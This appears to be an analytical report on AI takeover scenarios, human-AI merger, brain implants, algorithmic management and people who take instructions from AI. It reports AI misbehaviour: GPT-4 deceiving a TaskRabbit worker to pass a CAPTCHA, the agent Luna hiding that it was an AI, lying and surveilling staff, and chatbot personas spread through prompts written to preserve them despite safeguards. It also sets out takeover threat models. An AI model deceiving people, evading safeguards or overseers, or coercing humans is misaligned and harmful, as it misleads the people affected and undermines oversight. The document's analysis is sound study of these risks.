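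Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while depending on people for key physical tasks. Those people would be instruments of the AI, and their main source of power would be refusing to work.

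People would lose that power as the AI needed fewer of them. Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and she can imagine the number falling to thousands while robots do the rest. Lee thinks it would stay much higher, because people have to be on site when equipment fails, such as when a machine jams at a mine in Chile. If the number did fall to thousands, nearly everyone else could become surplus, and the AI could coerce or bribe the few thousand people it still needed much more easily than it could millions.

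Human labour might be most valuable just before AI can do all of it. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move into the remaining jobs. At that point, an AI would have equally strong reasons to keep people healthy and working and to automate the last jobs. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, uses "supremacy" for the next stage, when removing people from an industry would raise its output. Chess has already reached this stage, since a computer now plays worse with a human partner than alone.

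### How little survival would cost

An AI could let people live without having any use for them, as people do with most horses today. Yudkowsky calculates that if a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but won't hand over unless he wants to.

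In his LessWrong post, Soares gives two reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. It could use the energy in living things and in the sunlight they depend on, and people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. Replying in the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He said the biggest drawback of sparing people would be a delay of perhaps a month while the AI expanded without wrecking the climate.

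Christiano argued that sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a very faint preference would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy enough to include some slight concern for the civilisation that made it. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, because rival AIs at war might grab everything within reach, a weak AI might kill people to win, or an AI might simply dislike people.

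Soares had argued in his post that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. But in his reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. Such an AI might build its own version of humans, which he did not count as sparing people. He also accepted that an AI might store people's brain states to sell to aliens who valued them, though this wouldn't require any living people. Another commenter first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

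Christiano has the stronger argument about how few resources an AI would need to spare humanity, and Yudkowsky's figure of half a billionth falls within Christiano's range. Yudkowsky replies that there are far too many possible $77 purchases for Arnault to make any particular one by chance. But humanity would hardly be a random item to an AI that had learned from human writing. We can still only guess whether learning from it would lead the AI to care about people, dislike them or neither.

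An AI that cared only slightly about people might not give them much of a life, either. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 200,000 times less than the sunlight falling on Earth. Such an AI could use most of that sunlight's energy by keeping people indoors and taking the planet.

### Bees and their keepers

Very unequal species can also benefit each other for a long time. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them instead, because bees pollinate crops more cheaply than anything else does. In the late 1980s, growers of greenhouse tomatoes stopped pollinating their plants by hand with vibrating wands and bought bumblebees instead. An AI might likewise keep people because they did something it couldn't easily copy, or in case they proved useful later.

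The tomato growers are a good reason not to assume that machines always win. But bees find much of their own food and can't build a rival to their keeper, whereas people might build a rival AI. Guarding against human rebels might be feasible, as one of Christiano's allies argued in the LessWrong discussion, since even several AI guards per person would use a small share of the AI's total resources. The guards would still use a lot of resources compared with what one person's work is worth. And an AI that only wanted to keep its options open could store human genomes, as the one in *AI 2027* does, which would take far fewer resources than feeding a population.

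### What centuries of use would require

People would work for an AI for centuries only if they did some job that was worth more to it than the resources needed to support them, and if the AI, which would always be looking, never found a way to do that job with fewer resources. If it had a 5 per cent chance of finding one each year, the chance that people were still needed after a hundred years would be about 0.6 per cent. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, that figure would still be only 37 per cent. For people to have an even chance of being needed after two centuries, the yearly chance would have to stay below about 0.35 per cent.

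The odds would be much better if the AI wanted something that only people could provide, such as human company or human approval. But it would then have a motive to edit or breed them until they provided it better, and it would no longer need them if it found a substitute that satisfied it equally well. If it wanted labour, people would remain useful only if the human body kept some practical advantage that neither machines nor engineered organisms could match. This is possible on Lee's view, since he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient, though he also thinks that enough smart AI would probably find a way.

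## Who is in control when a person and an AI are joined

Merging with AI is supposed to keep people from being replaced as horses were, but it does so only if the human part still influences decisions. Supporters expect that it will. Musk hopes the AI will serve a person's wants as the cortex serves the older drives. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) leaves goals and value judgements to the human and gives the AI the pattern-finding and calculation. Critics expect that the human will either slow the system down until somebody bypasses them, or be told what the system will do without having chosen it. A person could lose control to a device within one lifetime, unlike Rainey's mitochondrion, which became subordinate through evolution.

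A person controls a joined system to the extent that their choices change what the whole system does. The test is to change the person's choice, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changes to match. A manager who would sign any plan the AI produced isn't in control, even though no plan goes ahead without their signature.

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. This can't show who leads, because mutual information is the same in both directions. It would be equally high whether the AI did whatever its user wanted or the user did whatever the AI suggested. Their alternative is to measure how far a person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. That comes closer to measuring control, although a person could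 score well on it even if their conclusions had no effect on what the system did.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people think about as slowly as they type. They estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. This contradicts Musk's argument about bandwidth, which assumes that people think much faster than they type.

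Their method is to work out how many different results a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. They told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Since 1,000 is roughly 2 multiplied by itself ten times, that makes 10 bits. For a typist working at 120 words a minute, the calculation is:

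2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

An English character carries about one bit of information because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. Typists rely on this predictability and type much more slowly when the letters are random.

To check whether movement was the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The player first studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and turns the faces from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second while hardly using his hands. The rate is 18 bits per second for memorising a shuffled pack of cards at record speed, and 10 for playing the video game StarCraft professionally.

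Each of the six million cone cells in a human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the whole eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. People act on roughly one in every hundred million of those bits.

Estimates vary around the figure of 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. It also gives 13 for listening to a presentation and 39 for speaking, measured across 17 languages. The speaking figure is higher because it makes less allowance for how predictable sentences are. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the mental control that selects what reaches consciousness at only 3 to 4 bits per second. But even 50 bits per second would be a tiny fraction of a computer's output.

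A more serious objection concerns what people do without thinking. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting processes such as walking could give much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that he and Andrew Pruszynski later argued that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. Zheng and Meister had answered only a different version of this objection, which is that the brain unconsciously absorbs a great deal from what it sees. They calculated that kittens raised among vertical stripes needed to learn just two bits to adapt.

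Sauerbrei is probably right about movement, such as keeping one's balance, but steering an AI depends on deliberate choices, and the estimate measures those. However, all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so the brain might form plans at a faster rate that no one has detected.

### How fast the implants are

The best long-term record of a speech implant is *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), which follows a man with ALS for nearly two years. When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, software estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words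 and kept a full-time job. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right.

His everyday speed averaged 56 words a minute. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports a record of 78 words a minute, set with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, and puts natural conversation at 160. The table converts these speeds to bits as it does the typist's. It also includes pointing devices, for which researchers measure bits by how quickly and accurately people hit targets on a screen. The figures for the headband and mouse come from a 2026 test, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

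| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant in daily use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fastest speech implant, small vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 at most |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Cursor controlled by an implant (Card and colleagues) | – | 2.9 |
| Cursor controlled by a headband | – | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Ordinary mouse | – | 4.8 to 6.4 |

Neuralink reported a higher cursor speed in 2024, when Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second on a similar test. The newest speech result came in November 2026, when doctors and engineers in Shanghai said a woman with ALS could communicate in Mandarin through two implants, one of which reads the signals behind the language's tones. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) gives her speed as about 80 characters a minute, or 110, with somewhat more errors,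 when she mouthed the words silently.

None of these systems beats a healthy person with a keyboard, though comparisons between the systems are rough. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that the text on a screen may be an exact transcript, a paraphrase or just a choice from a list of candidates, depending on the system.

### One reader and a hundred agents

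Suppose a person is joined to 100 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so together the agents write 3,750 words a second. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time reading, to read what the agents write in one hour. With 10,000 agents, roughly the number OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem, the person would need 90,000 hours.

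A person can still steer despite this, because a good decision can take very few bits to communicate. A jury can hear evidence for a month and then settle a case with one bit, guilty or not guilty. Ten bits are enough to pick one plan out of a thousand, so even at human speed a person could redirect the agents many times an hour.

It would be hard for the person to know which plan to pick. To keep up with the 100 agents, the person would need a summary that kept only one word in every 900, and whoever wrote it would largely determine what the person decided. Unlike a jury, which hears from two opposing lawyers, the person would have only one account to rely on.

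Spot checks are better at catching an AI's repeated bad behaviour than a single bad act. If the person read a random one-900th of the output, they would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful instruction that appeared once. If the agents repeated it 900 times, the chance of seeing at least one copy would be about 63 per cent. The person would therefore probably miss a single bad act, even one that could cause serious harm.

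### What a faster link would change

A faster link to the brain wouldn't close a gap of this size. Even if an implant let someone read ten times as fast, the 100 agents would still be 90 times faster. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he used, and suggest that he could just use a telephone. They are a little too dismissive, since a telephone doesn't transmit what someone is looking at or detect that they are confused. A link that supplied this context would save the user from explaining it.

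In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) separates three things that people call bandwidth: how much neural activity a device can record, how much of that activity software can interpret, and how much the person means to express. A big increase in the first may produce only a small one in the third. In 2025, the implant maker Paradromics reported that its device had transmitted more than 200 bits per second from the brains of sheep, but it did so by working out which tones the animals were hearing, so the figure doesn't measure intended expression.

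People often prepare words they decide not to say and plan movements they then cancel. An implant that acted on all of these would be faster, but it would do things the person had decided against. Jiang expects that as recording of brain activity improves, the time users take to select and confirm what they intend will limit the system's speed. If the AI separated intentions from passing thoughts, the system would be faster because users made fewer of the decisions.

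The man in Card's study shows how this can work well. The decoder sometimes produced fluent sentences he hadn't meant, including one about "premium waters for the anna doll". He could correct the text by looking at buttons on the screen, and did so for about 13 per cent of his sentences. He marked a further 26 per cent as mostly correct and left them alone. Checking the text took time, but it kept the words his own. He could also switch on a privacy mode that stopped the recording.

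More electrodes would still help people with paralysis, by reducing errors and letting them control a robotic arm smoothly instead of through a few fixed commands. A faster link into the brain might also speed up learning, but Jiang doubts that it could install a skill. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of their hands and on years of correcting mistakes, so the same pattern of brain activity wouldn't work in another person's body. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle also doubts that sending more information into the brain would make people think faster, since the senses already deliver far more than anyone can use. The concession is notable because the article comes from Paradromics, which would benefit if people believed the opposite.

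Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and concepts into the brain, as Sutskever's version of merger would require. If it could, the person would be able to judge the agents' work without reading it, and much of the argument from slowness would fail. But the person would then be relying on an understanding that the AI had put there.

### What happens in teams

People already work with AI through screens, and researchers have tested what each contributes. An early success came in chess, before programs became too strong to benefit from a human partner. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers.

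*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the human was the stronger partner, but adding a human usually made the results worse when the AI was stronger. Most of those experiments used systems far weaker than today's, so human partners now have less to add on many tasks.

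Newer studies find that AI helps people a lot, but they show little sign that people improve on what the AI does alone. In a trial of 92 doctors that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2025, those using the chatbot GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about patient care than those using ordinary references. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In a 2025 experiment at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one employee with AI produced ideas about as good as those of a pair working without it.

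Joining a person to an AI can also waste what the AI knows. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Users left out important details and often didn't adopt the right answer when the chatbot suggested it. A closer link might well help, though users could have typed the missing details in a few seconds.

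Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave came closest to testing who is in control, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave nearly 1,400 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that they had secretly set to give wrong answers some of the time. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", a danger Gutoreva and colleagues also warn of. Changing the AI's answer changed what most people said, so the AI had most of the control. People overruled it more often when they earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether they were right, so surrender depends partly on habit and motivation.

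However, overruling a good AI can easily make results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right and a person overrules it ten times. To break even, the person must correct five wrong answers, because the other five overrulings replace right answers with wrong ones. If the AI gets 99 right, someone who overrules it twice can at best break even. A company that cares only about results will eventually tell its staff to stop overruling the AI, and on these figures it would be right.

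This reasoning applies only to questions that have correct answers. Someone who wants to live near their mother isn't making a mistake by staying, even if the AI calculates that they would earn more elsewhere. People could therefore reasonably keep control of goals even if an AI were better at everything else. But a goal as broad as "make the company succeed" leaves nearly every decision to the AI, including whom to dismiss and what to sell.

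### Reading a brain and writing to it

In the cases so far, the person could compare what the system did with what they wanted. If a speech implant produces the wrong word, its user can see the mistake because their intention hasn't changed. A device that writes to the brain may also change the intention. The person's choices would still determine what the system did, so they would pass the test for steering even if somebody else had shaped those choices. Steering therefore needs a second condition, that whoever controls the device isn't secretly producing the wants behind the person's choices.

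Doctors already use implants to alter brain activity. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in the brain, and a device like a pacemaker sends pulses through them to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and other disorders. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a patient in the Netherlands with severe Parkinson's who could move when the stimulation was on but became manic. With it off, his mind was clear but he was confined to bed. Before his doctors could respect his choice between the two, they had to decide in which state he had the authority to make it. They asked him while the stimulation was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

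Newer stimulators detect brain rhythms linked to symptoms and adjust their pulses in response, in some cases within ten milliseconds. The 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that a controller that keeps learning could drift away from the behaviour its makers tested, without the patient or the doctor noticing. Someone could also break into a stimulator's wireless connection and deliberately change the stimulation, which researchers call "brainjacking".

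The essay also goes too far in claiming that there are no practical obstacles between stabilising a patient's mood and nudging their decisions. Lifting someone's mood is much easier than making them want a particular car, and nobody knows which pattern of stimulation would create that desire. But a device could be useful to a car dealer without that knowledge, by making the wearer slightly more cheerful whenever they walked into the showroom.

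This kind of influence doesn't require surgery either. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) mention two headbands, sold as sleep aids, that monitor brain activity and play sounds to alter it. They fear that AI connected to the brain could steer people's choices in milliseconds, before people were aware of any influence. They also say that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts, and that decoding language from brain scans takes hours of training with a willing participant.

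### Who has power over an implant

*The Borg are coming*, a short post on LessWrong, points out that the technician who designs an implant and the surgeon who installs it decide where it reads and writes, and under what conditions. The same technology could support a merger that people freely joined or, in the post's worst case, let a dictator turn prisoners into obedient parts of a state's AI. No existing device could do that to prisoners, but the maker of an implant always knows more about it than its owner does.

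Whoever updates an implant's software has power over its owner for much longer than the surgeon does. An update may replace the version the owner agreed to. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may change by themselves and which need new approval. The essay also proposes keeping every earlier version so that doctors could restore one. If AI systems came to write and approve the updates, they would have this power over every owner, whatever the original designers had intended.

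Control depends just as much on permission and money. For the first 281 days, the man in Card's study could use his implant only when a research assistant was there, two to four times a week. After the trial's terms changed to let his carers connect it, his use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies making artificial retinas went out of business, leaving patients with hardware in their eyes that was no longer supported.

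The clearest example is Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy. In 2010 she joined a trial of an implant from the American company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain monitored her for signs of an approaching seizure, and a handheld device warned her with a light so that she could take medication or get somewhere safe. She became much more confident and came to feel that the device was part of her, telling the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that it "became me".

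NeuroVista then ran out of money, and the people running the trial advised the participants to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers, offering to remortgage their house. She resisted removal longer than anyone else in the trial, but surgeons eventually took the implant out. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook suggested that removing a device like this against someone's wishes could violate their human rights.

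There were medical reasons to remove the implant, since nobody would have maintained it or dealt with a fault. But she lost what she regarded as part of herself because a small company failed to raise more money, and no AI company or hostile government was involved. Her device only read her brain, and a merged person whose memory or reasoning ran on a supplier's computers would have far more to lose.

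### A legal duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law to treat AI connected to the brain somewhat as it treats doctors and lawyers. Clients can't easily check a lawyer's work and have to reveal private matters, so the law requires the lawyer to act in their interests. Someone with a brain-connected AI is in a weaker position, because they can't see how it interprets their brain signals. Under the proposal, developers would have legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and would also build those duties into the AI.

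Suppose a headset can tell when its wearer is tired and likely to agree to things. The duty of confidentiality would stop the company from selling that information to a shop. The duty of loyalty would also stop the company from using the information to time its own advertisements, which a privacy law might permit if the wearer had once clicked "accept". The duty of care would require the company to test an update properly before sending it to thousands of wearers.

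The AI's duties would be hard to enforce if wearers never noticed a violation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose outside oversight and a "guardian model" to help keep the AI to its duties. The proposal would be more reassuring if someone other than the device's maker controlled the guardian, since a maker that wanted to cheat could otherwise alter both the guardian and the AI.

Loyalty to a person's interests can also conflict with loyalty to their decisions. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can only advise and prescribe. An implant that wrote to the brain might remove the craving without asking, and its maker could sincerely say that this was for the patient's benefit. Unless the duty of loyalty put the patient's decisions first, it could turn the implant into a private version of the guardian AI, acting for the patient's benefit but leaving them no way to refuse.

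### What the law requires so far

Most existing rules protect information from the brain. Few say much about changing what happens inside it.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover writing to the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Technology must respect physical and mental integrity, and the law must protect brain activity and the information from it | Yes, in principle |
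| Colorado (2024) | Companies need consent to process neural data, but only if they use it to identify people | No |
| California (2024) | People can tell companies to limit their use of neural data | No |
| Montana (2025) | Companies need express consent to collect neural data, and further consent to pass it on | No |
| Connecticut (in force since July 2026) | Companies need consent to process data from the brain and spinal cord | No |
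| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (2025) | Governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and discourage non-medical use on children | Yes, but it isn't binding |

Chile has already applied its rule. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of the company's headsets. Girardi had championed the amendment, so this was partly a test case, but it showed that a court could make a foreign company comply.

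UNESCO's recommendation covers more than the American laws. It warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or build profiles of their staff, and calls for tighter rules on products that might influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Each government decides whether to turn any of this into law.

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that distort people's behaviour through techniques they aren't aware of, if this is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a manipulative implant, though someone would have to prove both the influence and the harm. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* says the Act also treats AI that interfaces with the body as high-risk and requires human oversight of it.

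The essay proposes stricter limits on the devices themselves. An implant would have to interpret brain signals internally and send out only the resulting command, so that neither the company nor a hacker could collect the other signals. A stimulator could vary its pulses only within approved limits. Commercial devices would read only the brain areas that control movement, unless the patient agreed to more. Current speech implants could work within these limits because they already read those areas. But the limits would rule out most of what advocates of merger want, because an AI can't share in someone's reasoning if it has access only to their attempts to move.

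None of the four American state laws would have helped Leggett, because nobody had misused her data. She needed someone with a duty to keep her implant working after NeuroVista failed, and money set aside to pay for it. Regulators could require both before a company operates on its first patient.

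## People who already take instructions from AI systems

People can act as part of a system that an AI directs without having an implant. Software tells couriers where to ride, AI agents have hired shop staff, and some chatbot users have spent months publishing what a chatbot wrote for them. How close these people come to being instruments depends on who set the goal they serve, what they knew about it, and whether they could refuse or leave.

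### Software that manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, such as planning shifts, timing tasks or rating performance. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers reported whether their firms had any of fifteen kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

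| Share of managers whose firms have such tools | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

In Europe, the overall share ranged from 76 per cent in Italy to 81 per cent in France. American firms also use more of the tools, with over three-quarters of American managers reporting at least ten of the fifteen.

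The OECD's definition is broad enough to include ordinary shift-planning software, and even the collection of data about workers that nobody then processes. Some of the tools involve no AI. The figure of nine in ten American firms therefore doesn't measure how many have AI managing their workers. Across the six countries, fewer managers reported tools for sanctioning poor performance (14 per cent) than tools for rewarding good performance (23 per cent).

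In most of these firms, workers can presumably still take a complaint to a human manager, but the manager may not be much help. Among managers who used the tools, 27 per cent said it was a problem that people couldn't follow the logic of the software's decisions, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Workers often know even less. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a trade-union survey of about 1,400 European workers, found that one in three were uninformed about the tools.

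Software has much more power over people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, where it can hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes several studies of these workers. In a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, reported in 2025, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share could be lower.

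App drivers can refuse a ride, but they may be penalized for it. Drivers told Human Rights Watch, in research covering about a dozen countries and published in 2026, that they accepted rides they thought were unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The system could therefore penalize strikers even if nobody had designed it to break strikes.

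They can also delete the app, but some are so poor that they can realistically leave only if another job is waiting. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, workers earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, and over half had been too short of money to eat properly for a whole day at some point in the previous year.

### Reverse centaurs

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow calls people in this position reverse centaurs, meaning people who have to assist a machine. A centaur is a person whom a machine assists. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026) gives the example of a driver whose car warns her when she drifts out of her lane as a centaur, and Amazon's van drivers as reverse centaurs. Licklider made almost the same distinction in 1960, when he refused to count a system as symbiosis if the people in it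 were there mainly to help the machine.

Doctorow extends the term to office work. A programmer who must review impossible amounts of AI-produced code is a reverse centaur, according to the description of his book in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026). Suppose she can properly check 300 lines an hour and her company's agents write 3,000. She must either delay nine-tenths of the code or approve most of it unread. If a serious mistake gets through, she is on record as having approved it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

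Her employer could slow the agents down or hire nine more reviewers, and she would then be an ordinary centaur. The pace is therefore a business decision, and Doctorow thinks the motive is to save on salaries. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says AI companies promise investors that a boss will replace a worker with AI, keep half the salary and pay the AI company the other half. These examples don't show how many jobs are like this.

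Doctorow dismisses worries about superintelligence because he doesn't think more chips and training data will produce it. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an admirer's review of his book, accepts his concept of the reverse centaur but disputes this dismissal. The reviewer has a point, because concerns about reverse centaurs and superintelligence overlap. Companies rely on the people who check an AI's work to notice when it does something its makers didn't intend, and a programmer who approves nine-tenths of that work unread will miss most of this behavior too.

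### AI agents that hire people

In 2023 it was news that an AI had got a human to do something for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and carry out plans in the real world. When the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker could have refused, but didn't know an AI was asking and solved the puzzle. The model was far from acting independently, since the researchers had set the task and one of them operated the website on its behalf.

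Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents pay them in cryptocurrency to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events.

At first there was very little work. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, counted 70 agents against a claimed 70,000 registered people, and reported that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied for one $40 job picking up post, but it still didn't get done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's later figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups, but this is a poor guide to how many people do paid work there. The JURIST commentator,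 for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity.

JURIST also notes that the agent doing the hiring usually works for a company or a developer. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founders mention an AI-managed laundromat and jobs collecting data for AI and robotics companies. They expect AI to create more work for people, but some of these jobs may reduce it in the long run, since robotics companies need such data to build machines that can work without human help.

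Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, has put an agent in charge of employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an agent called Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to Blooloop. Luna, which runs on a model from Anthropic, had a company credit card, a phone, email and access to the security cameras. It chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. AI Directory's *Andon Labs Opens San Francisco Store Managed by AI Agent Luna* reports that Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI.

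The two workers have more protection than most people who work through an app. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs employs them directly and guarantees their pay. It has run the same kind of experiment with a café, where the lead agent recruited a barista. But Luna watches its staff through the cameras and is an unreliable boss. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that it claimed to have signed the lease, told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's list of countries. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classes the shop as an AI incident rather than a hazard, on the ground that the false statements and surveillance directly harmed people's rights.

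Andon Labs doesn't expect the shop to make money and calls it a controlled experiment. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs post in Luna's voice, similarly says the company could have provided a simulation but gave Luna "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". The employees sell goods for Luna, and Andon Labs also uses them to study it.

### Chatbot personas that users spread

Some people have done a great deal of unpaid work for a chatbot. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who came to believe their chatbot had awakened as a conscious being and then spread its writings online. Most cases began in or after April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The chatbots' personas had a lot in common even when their users had apparently never met. They wrote in mystical terms about spirals and consciousness, and about wanting to continue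 existing after a chat ended.

On Reddit, where Lopez found most of the cases, these users gradually stopped posting about their old interests and let the chatbot write most of what they published. Some shared short texts that would bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others saved a description of their chatbot's persona so it could continue in another company's model. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, Lopez reports that about 30 per cent of cases led to a larger project, such as a website, an online community or a campaign for AI rights. One user joked about being one of the "copy and paste bots".

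Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. This method can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because it finds only people who post in public. She could see few conversations from their start, so she usually couldn't tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested spreading the persona. She judged most of the relationships harmful, mainly because the chatbot reinforced false beliefs, but a reader reasonably asked what data supported "most".

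At least sometimes, the user acted first. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, the user pasted it into several conversations and kept improving it, and the chatbot then praised the user for having built something conscious.

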